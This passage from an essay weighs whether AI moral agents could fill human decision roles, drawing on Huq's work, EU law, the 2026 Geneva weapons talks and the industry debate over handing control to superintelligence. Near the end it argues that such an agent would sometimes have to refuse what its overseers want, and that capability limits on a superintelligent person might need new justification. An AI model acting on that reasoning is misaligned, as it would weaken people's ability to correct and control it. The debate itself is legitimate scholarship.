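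A human reviewer can also end up approving an AI's decisions with little scrutiny. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI in unemployment cases and cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The system would read the hearing transcript and recommend a decision for a human referee to check. A referee who agreed would sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so referees might sign decisions without using much judgement of their own.

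An appeal takes time, so it can correct a prison sentence or a welfare payment but not a missile strike that has already happened. In medicine, a patient can contest their place on a transplant waiting list, but an appeal can't recover a kidney that surgeons have already given to someone else. Irreversible decisions are therefore a bad place to start using AI moral agents, even if their first decisions are as good as a human's.

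Citizens can also protect themselves by withdrawing a machine's authority altogether. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions, which were far less reliable. This was probably a bad way to find pipes, but it shows that the residents had kept their power over the tool. To keep that power over AI judges, a country would have to continue training human judges and giving them some of the cases, which would use up part of the money it had hoped to save.

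### The weak case for a general right to a human

Huq, a legal scholar, doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. He considers four grounds for one and finds none sufficient: accuracy across the population, a person's interests in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for state decisions to be reasoned and individual, and harmful effects on others. He would mostly rely instead on a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, which he thinks would usually deal with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

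He recognises the fear behind demands for human involvement. He retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. This is a good argument for having someone conscientious check the result, but an AI moral agent might be conscientious too.

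Huq was writing about predictive tools, but his conclusion is stronger for AI moral agents, which could hear arguments, give reasons and consider each case individually. That would meet his second and third grounds, and the first disappears when they are as accurate as humans. Harmful effects on others could remain, such as the loss of human judges' skills. For present systems, though, good calibration doesn't answer Marsh's complaint, because a well-calibrated system could still treat nothing about Marsh as a reason. Huq's argument leaves room for a narrower right to a human decision, which would apply only when the decision is grave and the machine isn't a moral agent.

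*A Right to a Better Decision*, a Regulatory Review piece on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may give way to calls for AI ones. If it does, the objection from convention will weaken too. But a right to the better decision doesn't help us choose between a human and a machine that decide equally well.

### Whether the law names humans or a capacity

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are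 no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how good the human review has to be.

An AI moral agent would still be software, so its decisions would presumably count as automated processing. The remedy also explicitly requires a human. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk systems, which include some used in courts and for welfare benefits, to design them so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively and can override or stop them. In law, a natural person is a human being, not an artificial person such as a company, so making an AI system a legal person would not qualify it as an overseer.

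European lawmakers don't necessarily accept the humans-only argument just because their laws name humans. Laws often name something easy to check in place of the quality that matters. Voting laws, for example, set a minimum age because officials can't test every citizen's maturity. Similarly, lawmakers may name humans because humans usually have understanding and can answer for what they do. Naming humans also stops a company from avoiding the rules by claiming that its product understands people. As long as nobody can verify moral agency, this approach is sensible even for someone who thinks that only capacities matter.

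The reasons people give for such rules often do concern the decision-maker's capacities. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines would improve on it. They say deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity that humans should have the final say or a power of review in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that people need explanations and a way to challenge decisions. An AI moral agent could provide explanations and respond to challenges, so a defender of the rule would need another reason to require a human.

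American courts have so far been more cautious. In 2016, according to Huq, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The ruling leaves the judge in charge of the decision, but it doesn't settle what a court should say about an artificial judge that could weigh the score itself.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

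The main diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons, held under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate. A group of government experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide later whether it should be binding.

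The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the US had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines and that, according to two EU diplomats, the UK, Japan and Israel were among the others that resisted binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability.

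Like the EU's laws, the proposals in Geneva mostly specify that humans must be in control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper from the group's chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But the quotation in Stanciuc's headline is about a capacity, that of being held accountable. If the objection is that nobody can hold a machine accountable, it would be a weaker reason to keep humans in control of a machine that people could hold accountable.

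An armed AI moral agent would probably still count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the group had agreed only provisionally. The definition describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. But the agent would also resemble a soldier, so negotiators would have to choose between banning it as a weapon and giving it the duties and protections of a combatant.

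The failure to agree on an autonomous weapons treaty is not much evidence against the dignity objection. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the US preferred voluntary norms. Someone could hold either position and still think that being killed by a machine is incompatible with dignity.

### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In the same month, a public argument began over giving AI much broader powers. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The report cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge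 even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that carries out a task such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Axios stood by its report.

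Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over from humans. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it would be good.

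At the end of the month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails in a "Manchester Compact". One is that AI does what we want, and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

Several of these positions would stay the same if AI systems became moral agents. The case for self-driving cars is that they save lives, which doesn't depend on whether the car understands why lives matter. Ball predicts a consensus, and moral agency wouldn't make that consensus any more or less likely. Amodei's appeal to democratic legitimacy would also still apply, because being a moral agent doesn't give anyone the right to govern.

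The same is true of the worry about power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If a superintelligent system had a will of its own, people who fear domination would have more reason to want such limits. But if the system were also a person, the limits might need a new justification, because it could ask why others were entitled to restrict its abilities.

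Burnham's first guardrail would have to change the most. We can reasonably require a tool to do what we want, but a moral agent would sometimes have to refuse. A judge who did whatever the government wanted would be a bad judge, whether human or AI. Burnham could keep the second half of the guardrail, since citizens already need ways to tell when judges are going wrong and to step in. He also says that elected governments must shape AI's future, and they could do this by deciding which offices an AI moral agent may hold and how to remove it.
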